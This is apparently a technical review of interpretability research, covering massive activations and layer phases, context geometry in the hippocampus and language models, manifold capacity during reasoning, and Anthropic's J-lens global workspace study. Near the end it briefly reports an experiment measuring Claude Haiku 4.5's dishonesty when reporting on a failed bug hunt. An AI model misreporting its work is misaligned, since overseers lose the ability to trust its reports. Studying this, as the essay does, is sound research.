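| Points compared | Last tokens of 10,000 passages | All the tokens of one prompt |
| Includes the first token | No | Yes |
| Depends on | Distances between near neighbours | Total squared length in each direction |
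| Middle layers | High | Low |

Suppose that at some layer, the first token of every 20-token passage has a hidden state of length 1,000 pointing in the same direction. The other tokens' hidden states have length 10, and the last token's varies in 30 independent directions across passages. Within any one passage, *c* is 1,000²/(19 × 10²), or about 526, so a single direction captures at least 99.8 per cent of the squared length and the entropy is close to zero. Across passages, the last tokens still have an intrinsic dimension of 30, which the massive activation does not directly affect because the first token is not among the points.

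*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. It estimated the entropy of hidden states at a fixed token position across 262,144 sentences and found that entropy rose with depth in Llama 3.2-1B. It used a different method to estimate entropy, so the figures are not directly comparable, but this comparison across inputs also gave no sign that the middle layers had lost information.

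The two measures could disagree even on the same points. Adding one very large vector to every hidden state would push the entropy towards zero, because the states would all point in nearly the same direction. The distances between the states and their intrinsic dimension would not change.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built a broader theory on these findings, in which a language model processes text in three phases:

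1. In roughly the first 20 per cent of layers, attention is spread widely and tokens exchange information.
2. From about 20 to 85 per cent, massive activations compress the hidden states, and attention sinks largely stop the exchange.
3. In the last 15 per cent, the tokens' lengths become more equal and attention focuses on particular nearby tokens, which refines the prediction.

The attention patterns are the strongest part of the evidence because they show a change in what the layers do with the text, not only in the shape of the hidden states. A score for how widely heads spread their attention was about 0.7 or higher in the early layers, then dropped abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the last layers, many heads attended mainly to the current token or the one before it. Bloom 1.7B, which represents word positions differently, was an exception and went back to broad attention at the end.

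The idea that the middle layers compute with compressed information is much more speculative. It relies on an entropy measure that one long hidden state can dominate even when every other token keeps its information. The researchers suggest that stopping the exchange prevents tokens from becoming too similar, which is plausible. The ablation could have tested this by measuring whether tokens became more alike and the model's predictions got worse without sinks, but the results cover only entropy, sinks and hidden-state lengths.

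Shi and colleagues measured performance when they interfered with the first token. Starting at the layer where massive activations appear, they zeroed some of the numbers that attention receives from this token, choosing those that normalisation weights most heavily. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10 per cent of the numbers raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9. They conclude that weakening attention sinks helps but eliminating them does harm.

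The large fall shows that this trained model relies on its first token. The small gain is less convincing, because the same method slightly lowered all five scores in a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The fall also doesn't show that language models in general need sinks. Sun and colleagues trained models with a form of gated attention, which lets each head reduce its own output, and those models had almost no sinks but predicted text nearly as well. A trained model can fail without a component it has learned to depend on, even if another model could learn to work without that component from the start.

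Task performance also supports the theory. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used each layer's hidden states to predict the next token, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed low until around the middle of the network and then rose. Linear probes trained on the same questions did best between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the network. The researchers argue that classification benefits from compression, while generating text also needs the final phase.

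The match with the second phase could easily occur by chance, because that phase covers about 65 per cent of the network and a randomly chosen layer would probably fall inside it. The work of Skean and colleagues also contains a counterexample. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, showed much milder changes in entropy, yet its intermediate layers also gave better results than its last. Good performance in the middle of a network therefore does not seem to require a deep compression valley.

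The models that Sun and colleagues trained with different normalisation would allow a better test. They predict text as well as the standard model but have much smaller activations, so researchers could check whether attention still narrows at the same depth and whether probes still do best in the middle layers. If both patterns remain, massive activations may mark the borders between phases in ordinary models, but they do not create them. If these patterns disappeared without making prediction worse, the three phases would be a by-product of one architecture rather than a general feature of how language models process text.

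## Inference and the geometry of context, in the hippocampus and in language models

When a set of rules changes, one can relearn each rule separately or infer from a single surprise that they have all changed together. A New Yorker in London who sees one car coming from the right can infer that cars will come from the right on other streets too.

Neuroscientists have found a geometric pattern that accompanies this kind of inference in the human hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A 2026 study found a similar pattern in language models. Both studies used tests that are harder to pass than an ordinary probe because they rule out any confound that varies between conditions. A confound common to all the conditions can still produce the pattern. The studies also compare successful sessions with unsuccessful ones, so the pattern may reflect good performance rather than a separate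 mechanism.

### Testing a probe on conditions it has not seen

Ordinary cross-validation holds out random examples, so the training data still includes every kind of example, whereas cross-condition generalisation holds out whole conditions. For instance, researchers might train a probe to tell two contexts apart using only trials with stimulus A, then test it on trials with stimulus B. Devbunova's test of evaluation probes on reformatted prompts used the same logic.

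The parallelism score measures how consistently the same change of context moves the hidden state in the same direction. For each stimulus, researchers subtract the mean hidden state in one context from the mean in the other, then average the cosines between the resulting vectors. A score of 1 means the directions are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. If the conditions can be paired in more than one way, researchers keep the highest score across all pairings. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) applied both measures to recordings from monkeys.

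Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and each of two stimuli appears in two contexts. The mean hidden states for the four combinations could form a square, or a shape in which two opposite sides are twisted relative to each other.

| | Square | Twisted |
|---|---|---|
| A in context 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| A in context 2 | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| B in context 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
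| B in context 2 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Context difference for A | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Context difference for B | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Probe trained on both stimuli, *w* = (0, 1, 1) | 4 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |
| Probe trained on A, *w* = (0, 1, 0), tested on B | 2 of 2 correct | Chance |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary probe decodes the context perfectly from both arrangements, as it would from almost any four points in three dimensions. The probe trained only on A gives both B points in the twisted arrangement a score of 0, so it does no better than chance on them.

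Scores below chance are also informative. If the B points were (1, −1, 2) and (1, 1, −2), the ordinary probe would still succeed, but the probe trained on A would get both wrong. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier that learned to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. When tested on the position of the prey the person was chasing, it was 73 per cent accurate. For prey the person had not chosen, it was 32 per cent accurate, because the brain activity for left and right was partly reversed.

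### What the stricter tests add

Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether the handwritten digits in images, which ranged from 1 to 8, were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a linear probe could read nearly all of these divisions almost perfectly. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report had significantly high cross-condition and parallelism scores, so these stricter measures singled out the properties that mattered to the task.

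But parallel directions don't identify a mechanism, because they may reflect how researchers built the network or what they trained it to report. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) cites experiments in which the choice of activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, affected how parallel the directions became. It also cites a proof that the directions are perfectly parallel in the last layer of a network that has reached the lowest possible loss.

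A single procedure that took the context as an input would also be expected to produce a square. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) notes that parallel directions help a network generalise from a few examples, because whatever it learns about the context for one stimulus applies to the others. This helps inference but doesn't require a separate inference mode.

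Suppose the correct response is "left" for A in context 1 and B in context 2, and "right" otherwise. This is an exclusive-or of stimulus and context, so no linear readout of the square can give the correct response, and the network needs a further non-linear step. In the twisted arrangement, the linear readout *w* = (0, 1, −1) gives the correct response every time. A network might therefore keep the context in a square while waiting for a stimulus, then twist the arrangement as it computes the response.

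### Recordings from monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues gave two monkeys a task of this kind. For each of four images, the monkey had to release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images. The monkeys usually got the first trial after a switch wrong, but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They had apparently inferred that the whole set of rules had changed.

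The researchers recorded from 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, decoding of the context generalised across conditions in all three areas. After the image appeared, a probe could still decode the context from one prefrontal area with about 90 per cent accuracy, but cross-condition accuracy fell to chance. The twisted arrangement therefore occurs in brains, and here the monkeys were choosing a response at the time, when it would be most useful.

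Cross-condition accuracy before the image was also lower on trials that the monkeys went on to get wrong, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, which is nearly as much in the prefrontal areas, but these estimates were about three times as uncertain and the drops were not significant. The data therefore do not show that the two measures differ, or that behaviour depends on the geometry and not on whether the information is present.

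In the human study, published in *Nature* in 2024, Hristos Courellis and colleagues recorded from more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each image, and whether a correct press earned 5 or 25 cents. Both depended on a hidden context that switched without warning. *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' account of the work, explains that performance on critical trials showed whether a patient had begun to infer the switches.

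In sessions with successful inference, the hippocampus represented the context, and its representations of both context and stimulus generalised across conditions. The researchers did not find this in the other five areas. The same structure appeared whether patients had worked out the rules or had received verbal instructions, which makes long practice with the task a less likely explanation.

The contrast may still reflect a difference in knowledge rather than processing. Patients who have not realised there are two contexts have no context to represent, so their brain activity would lack the pattern even if they processed each trial as everyone else did. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior researchers, described the structures only as correlated with the ability to infer. No one altered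 the hippocampal activity to see whether inference changed.

### The same task for language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) turned the task into text. Each line contained one of four made-up words, such as "baf", the correct response (left or right) and a reward of $25 or $5. After 15 to 32 lines, the correct response switched for all four words. They gave the model all the previous lines and the next word, then checked whether it gave "left" or "right" the higher probability. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

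This design controls surface features much better than most of the studies of reasoning and recall. Both contexts use the same words, responses and rewards equally often and in the same layout. Only the pairings differ, so a classifier that counted words could not identify the context.

Zeng and Wang classified each session by the model's accuracy on the second new word to appear after each switch, when the model had seen evidence of the change for only one other word. They labelled a session "inference present" if this accuracy was significantly above chance, and "inference absent" otherwise. They excluded sessions in which the model had not learned the rules by the end of each block. About 16 per cent of the base models' sessions showed inference, and the rate rose strongly with model size (*r* = 0.83).

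The researchers recorded hidden states just before the model gave its response. Their clearest analysis tested whether a probe for the context carried over from some made-up words to others:

| Context measure | All layers, inference absent | All layers, inference present | Higher layers, inference absent | Higher layers, inference present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
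| Cross-condition accuracy | 0.754 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.916 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.451 | 0.534 |

All three measures were higher in sessions with inference. Probes for the word itself were about 99 per cent accurate in both groups, so the hidden states were not more readable in general. Zeng and Wang conclude that the higher layers organise the context into a form that the model can apply to any word.

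But sessions without inference had much of the same structure. In the higher layers, a probe for the context still generalised to other words with 81 per cent accuracy. This looks more like one kind of representation that varies in strength than two separate modes of processing.

The labels also exaggerate the contrast. With 12 switches in a session, a model would need at least 10 correct answers to pass the significance test, so a session with 9 would count as "inference absent" although the model may well have been making inferences.

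### Other differences between the sessions

Larger models showed inference more often, so they account for a larger share of the sessions in the "inference present" group. Context was also easier to decode in larger models. The gap between the groups could therefore reflect model size, even if the geometry within each model was unrelated to inference. Zeng and Wang tested the gap by shuffling the labels across all sessions, which does not control for model size, whereas shuffling them within each model would.

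In their one comparison within the successful sessions, the researchers found that the context geometry was weaker on trials the model got wrong. Some of this weakening is unavoidable, because on the first trial after a switch the model has no information that the context has changed. It should therefore represent the old context and give the wrong answer, while the probe's label for that trial is the new context.

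Another problem is that, for the hidden states recorded before each new word, holding out a condition was no harder a test than ordinary cross-validation. The researchers grouped these states by the word that was about to appear, which was random, so each "condition" was a random sample of the same kind of state. Cross-condition accuracy for context was 0.91 with inference and 0.88 without, almost the same as ordinary accuracy.

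The parallelism score at this stage also depends on noise, so it does not directly measure how parallel the directions are. If each context difference consists of a common shift with squared length *s* and independent noise with squared length *n*, the expected cosine between two differences is about *s*/(*s* + *n*). The score's rise from 0.60 without inference to 0.70 with it would then mean that *s*/*n* rose from about 1.5 to 2.4. The context signal was stronger relative to the noise, but its direction need not have become more consistent.

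Zeng and Wang's broader analysis of all 35 ways of dividing the conditions has a different flaw. It held out one word from each context, and the two words were usually different. Suppose a network represents the word perfectly and the context not at all. If D is held out from context 1 and C from context 2, the training data include C only in context 1 and D only in context 2. The probe learns to associate C with context 1 and D with context 2, so it gets both held-out examples wrong. This happens in 12 of the 16 possible splits. In the other 4, where the held-out words match, the probe is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 12.5 per cent, which makes the usual chance level of 50 per cent the wrong baseline. This probably explains why the lower layers of the base models scored only 0.29. The analysis in the table avoids the problem because it uses the same words in both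 contexts.

Holding out words also does not remove a confound that affects every word equally. The two contexts alternated over 10 to 16 blocks, each containing all four words. A probe that decoded each block's position in the session could identify the context for any word, including one missing from its training data. This would raise both groups' scores, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it makes the high absolute scores less impressive. The researchers could have ruled it out by testing the probe on blocks held out of its training data.

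### Training models to change the geometry

Zeng and Wang also tried two kinds of fine-tuning. In the first, they trained models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions with different made-up words. After this training, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.48 to 0.64. Either change could have caused the other, or both could have resulted from something else the models learned.

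In the second, more informative kind, the researchers dropped the usual prediction objective and trained the models only to make certain directions parallel. They divided the hidden states into eight groups by context, correct response and reward, then trained the model so that changing one of these variables moved the hidden state in the same direction regardless of the other two. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 per cent, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Training only the higher layers improved this accuracy by 0.21, while training only the lower layers improved it by 0.05, which was not significant.

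This result shows that training on hidden states alone can improve behaviour. Zeng and Wang also take it as evidence that the geometry plays a functional role in inference. But the training sorted hidden states by the true context and the correct response, neither of which the model had yet received for the current trial. The model may have improved because it learned to represent the right answer, whether or not the directions needed to be parallel. Comparing it with models trained to predict the same labels, but with no reward for parallel directions, would distinguish these explanations.

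Fine-tuning also changes the network, so it cannot show how the original models solved the task, but steering could. Researchers could measure how the hidden state for one word differs between contexts, then add that difference to the hidden state while the model processes another word. If the model uses a common context direction, its answer should switch from left to right or from right to left. That would show only that the model uses the context, but evidence of separate mechanisms would require a double dissociation between inference after a switch and gradual relearning.

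### Separability during reasoning

Manifold capacity is another geometric measure, and it doesn't require training a probe. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) uses it to follow a model through a chain of reasoning. A manifold here is the cloud of hidden states for one class, such as all the expressions that evaluate to true. Capacity is higher when fewer dimensions are needed to separate the clouds.

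Suppose researchers project the hidden states onto *N* random directions. With enough directions, a hyperplane can still separate the two classes, and with too few it usually cannot. If *N*\* is the number at which separation becomes possible, the capacity for two classes is

α = 2/*N*\*.

If 10 random directions are enough, the capacity is 0.2, and if it takes 100, the capacity is 0.02. With random labels, 256 points would need about 128 directions, half their number, so the capacity would be about 0.016.

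*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) had earlier applied capacity to BERT and similar language models. When the model had to predict a hidden word, the capacity for words and parts of speech rose from layer to layer, meaning that these classes became more separable. When the word was visible, capacity started high and fell.

Chun and colleagues measured capacity over the course of a written answer. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 nested logical expressions, each with 31 steps, such as evaluating "True and False". The model got 99 per cent of the final answers right when it wrote out the steps and 59 per cent when it had to answer immediately.

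At layer 20, the capacity for each step's result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, then fell back almost to the random baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step needed the result. Chun and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, and in a task where the model had to decide whether a person described in a short paragraph met a set of criteria.

A linear probe's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent while the model worked on the next two steps, although capacity had already collapsed. Chun and colleagues argue that the probe detects information the model has merely retained, while capacity detects information that is ready for use. They also point out that measuring capacity requires no choice of regularisation or training split, either of which can affect a probe's accuracy.

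Despite these advantages, capacity can fall without making information harder for the model to use. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for true and −1 for false, and the model then adds large, unrelated values to the other numbers. Random directions will mix these values with the signal, so capacity will fall, but a later layer that reads only the true/false number will work exactly as before. Networks read learned directions rather than random ones, so capacity can miss information that they can easily use.

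The first peak is also unsurprising. The output layer is linear, so the hidden states must become separable by answer just before the model writes "True" or "False". The second peak remained when Chun and colleagues had the model write asterisks in place of the working, which makes it unlikely that the peak came from the model preparing to repeat the earlier results. But this does not show that the model needs the separation. The earlier results were still in the text, and attention could have copied them forward without the later step depending on how separable they were.

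The directions provide some evidence about mechanism. The innermost steps combine values given in the expression, and the other steps each combine two earlier results, one from the left and one from the right. The direction that separated true from false for the left-hand result was similar across steps, as was the direction for the right-hand result. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model applies the same local rule at each step. If so, it uses a single procedure throughout its reasoning, even though its hidden states move through very different regions.

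Chun and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, so the link between separability and use remains correlational. Researchers could test it with activation patching. When the capacity of an earlier result peaks for the second time, they could reverse that result along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answer to the later step changes to match. They could also make the same change between the two peaks, when capacity is low but the probe can still decode the result. If only the first change affected the answer, capacity would be a better guide than probe accuracy to when the model uses the information.

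## Reportable and automatic processing in Claude

People can report only part of what their brains do. A driver can explain why they took a detour, but not how they kept the car in its lane. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, describe a similar division in language models. They identify a small set of representations that Claude can put into words and reason with, and argue that much more processing happens automatically, without these representations.

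Their evidence is stronger than most of the evidence for other processing modes, because it comes mainly from experiments that change hidden states. It shows that Claude uses these representations in some multi-step reasoning. But none of the interventions damages automatic processing while sparing reasoning, so the evidence does not establish that the two have separate mechanisms.

### The global workspace theory

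According to Bernard Baars's 1988 global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and combine it with other information. The workspace holds little at a time, and information enters it abruptly. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the brain's response to a barely detectable stimulus either dies away quickly or spreads suddenly across many regions, which they call ignition. The theory concerns access to information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether a system with such a workspace has experiences.

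### The Jacobian lens

To find representations that Claude could put into words, Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to a hidden state affect the words the model produces. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has three steps.

The first step is to measure the effect of a hidden state on the final layer. Let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t*, and let *h*(final, *t′*) be the final-layer hidden state at the same position or a later one. Adding a very small vector δ to the first changes the second by approximately

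[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)] δ.

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number in the final hidden state changes as the *j*th number in the earlier hidden state increases.

The second step is to average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

*J*(ℓ) = average over *t*, *t′* ≥ *t* and texts of [∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)].

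The third step is to multiply J(ℓ) by the unembedding matrix *W*, which the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for each token. The product *W J*(ℓ) has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ that on average raises its token's score the most, either immediately or later in the text.

To see what the averaging does, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the row of *W* for "spider" is (1, 0). In one context the Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and in another it has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). Multiplying the "spider" row by each Jacobian gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to (1, 0). Increasing the first number makes "spider" more likely in both contexts, so its effect remains in the average. The second number has a larger effect in each context, but the two effects are opposite and cancel. The lens therefore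 finds what generally leads to a word, and it can miss information that the model uses in opposite ways in different contexts.

To read a hidden state, researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ), apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, and list the highest-scoring tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

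Unlike a linear probe, the J-lens needs no labelled dataset, so it cannot pick up a confound from the labels. The tuned lens, an older method, uses regression to predict the model's output from each layer. It predicted the next token better than the J-lens at every layer, but it was worse at finding unspoken intermediate concepts like "spider". The regression had learned what usually accompanies a hidden state, which was often the final answer. On multi-step questions, deleting J-lens directions changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting tuned-lens directions.

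### The J-space depends on a choice of sparsity

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors are overcomplete. They can span the whole space, and many different combinations of them add up to the same hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all combinations of *k* J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where *k* is small, usually 25 or less.

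A two-dimensional example uses the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). With *k* = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The closest point in it to the hidden state (3, 1) is (3, 0), which accounts for 90 per cent of the hidden state's squared length. With *k* = 2, the three vectors can form every point in the plane, so nothing lies outside the J-space.

The division between J-space and everything else therefore depends partly on *k*. The study used 10 vectors in its suppression experiments, 16 to split concept representations and 25 to split probes. These choices have an empirical basis, because beyond about 25 vectors in a typical hidden state, adding another improved the fit no more than adding a random direction. But this limit varied with the context. The method also picks vectors greedily, so it may select a near-synonym of the concept the model is using.

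### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In the simplest experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout. When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" coordinates in the hidden state, the model answered "Rugby".

A swap of this kind changes only two directions. If *V* contains the J-lens vectors for two concepts and *c* = *V*⁺*h* gives the hidden state's coordinates along them (*V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for overlap between the vectors), the new hidden state is

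*h′* = *h* + *V*(*c′* − *c*),

where *c′* is *c* with its two entries exchanged. If the coordinates are 5 for soccer and 1 for rugby, they become 1 and 5, and the rest of the hidden state stays the same.

This predictably changes the model's report, because the researchers selected the vectors for their effect on which words the model produces. The other properties of a workspace follow less directly from that selection.

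To test control on instruction, the researchers asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

Without an instruction, these concepts almost never appeared. But a follow-up found that merely mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added little. Telling the model not to think about the concept produced about the same rate as a mention alone. Only calling the concept irrelevant made the rate much lower. Most of the original effect may therefore be priming by the words of the prompt, though the drop for irrelevant concepts suggests some control.

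In another experiment, researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, and the word "python" rose sharply in the readout. They also built a difference-in-means probe for whether code really was Python and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction barely changed the probe's output, while real Python changed it a great deal. They found the same pattern for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The J-space can therefore change without a matching change in how the model represents the actual text. Priming may again explain why the word appeared, since the instruction contained it.

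### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The best evidence that Claude uses the J-space comes from questions with an unspoken intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the intermediate concept "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

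The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers' vectors. Swapping the vectors for intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping those for the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then finds its number of legs.

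They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. For each concept, they built a representation from averages of hidden states, without using the J-lens, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the reporting experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning experiment.

| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five reports | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
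|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The reporting results follow largely from the method, because the remainder is what is left after removing the directions that best promote particular words. The reasoning results are more informative because nobody chose the direction for "China" by its effect on the answer "Beijing". The small J-space component still changed such answers more than twice as often as the much larger remainder did.

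Gurnee and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that the remainder affects reasoning only through the J-space. But holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept in place at every layer. If the remainder represents France while the J-space still represents China, the two signals conflict, and the J-space signal may override the one in the remainder.

Arithmetic is a more demanding test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout in Opus 4.5 contained 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Patching with differences between average hidden states, which did not involve the J-lens, affected the answer at the same depths. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70 (63 + 7). Because 63 resembles neither answer and its effect depended on which step it replaced, this is strong evidence that later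 computation uses the intermediate result.

In the same example, swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space. The distinction between J-space and other processing therefore does not match the distinction between calculation and routine prediction.

Claude can also use one concept for several purposes. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the same swap from France to China often changed each answer to the correct one for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. The J-space may hold some concepts in a form that many processes can use, but these results do not show that it does so for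 concepts in general.

Another experiment changed what the model would say if someone interrupted it. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when asked to pause during a task, then tested it without asking for reflections. Its dishonesty score when reporting on a failed bug hunt fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 J-lens vectors for words like "honestly" and "ethical" raised the score to 0.22 but did not affect the original model. This links words the model could say to its behaviour even when it does not say them. Deleting 176 unrelated vectors from the trained model would help show whether the effect is specific to the vectors for these words.

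### An independent replication

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered a simpler explanation for the two-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a vector for "French" to a vector for "capital city". If "French" is (1, 0), "Chinese" is (−1, 0) and "capital city" is (0, 1), the sums (1, 1) and (−1, 1) could stand for Paris and Beijing. Swapping the nationality would then change the answer even if the model had not first identified a country and then looked up its capital.

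Nanda thinks the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap makes this unlikely in Claude. But in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. They suspect that their questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The arithmetic and poetry tests failed, possibly because of setup mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Swaps affected Qwen's reports only weakly. The lens found intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, and swapping the multilingual concepts changed the answers.

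Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated and that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, but takes no firm position on whether this space resembles a global workspace. The replication is good evidence that the lens can reveal useful content in another model, but much weaker evidence for the claim about reasoning. The two tests that most clearly involve several steps, arithmetic and two-step recall, either failed or had a simpler explanation. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model. This result limits how general the method is, but it is little evidence about Claude.

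### Layers, capacity and connections

Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. Before this band, the readouts are mostly noise. Within it, the same concepts persist across neighbouring tokens, and after it the readouts mainly predict the next token. The early border could reflect a limit of the lens, because an average linear effect may be a poor guide to layers far from the output.

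To check the border without the lens, the researchers mixed the input vectors for two countries in different proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 (on a scale of 0 to 100), it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly, which they compare to ignition in the brain. However, the switch began to sharpen at about layer 21, and hidden states outside the J-space also came to favour one country. A series of non-linear layers could resolve an ambiguous input like this without a workspace. In Qwen, Nanda's team found two or three overlapping bands where the study of Claude had found one, so the borders are open to the same doubts as other proposed phases across layers.

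The measured capacity of the J-space depends on what is counted. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at once in a typical hidden state, and they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 words were present after it had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The J-space was apparently representing "animals" through many related tokens rather than storing 80 separate items.

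Dehaene and colleagues compare this with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, and suggest that the J-space contains a small number of coherent ideas. That seems the better reading of the list experiment. The small share of variance is much less informative, because Lampinen and colleagues trained a network that relied on a feature explaining little of the variance.

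The researchers also looked for broadcasting, or making information available to many parts of the network. The feed-forward part of the next layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The selection method partly guarantees this, because amplifying a direction increases its effect on the output, and J-lens vectors point toward directions with large effects. For example, if later layers multiply the first number in a hidden state by 10 and the second by 1, and a token's unembedding row is (1, 1), the token's J-lens vector is (10, 1), which points almost entirely in the amplified direction.

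Disabling attention heads provides better evidence. The researchers chose the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that best copied J-lens vectors between positions. With these heads disabled, the rate at which the model reported a concept planted earlier in the prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Disabling the chosen heads changed the model's top prediction for ordinary text at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. The chosen heads therefore matter much more for reporting planted concepts than for most next-token predictions.

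### Tasks that do not need the J-space

Supporting a claim of two modes also requires showing that some tasks work without the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, then answered one of several questions. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in the language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern was the same across eight passages.

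This comparison controls for the text well because every task uses the same passage. It shows less clearly that continuing the passage bypasses the J-space. The swap did not change the passage's own hidden states, so attention could still have retrieved "Spanish" from them. A single mechanism that retrieves information from different places depending on the task could produce the same result.

The researchers avoided that problem in a second experiment by making the swap at every position. The model read text with regular line breaks, which it could continue correctly only by keeping track of line length. While it continued the text, numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping values in the forties for values in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the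 first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S", although the model never wrote a number.

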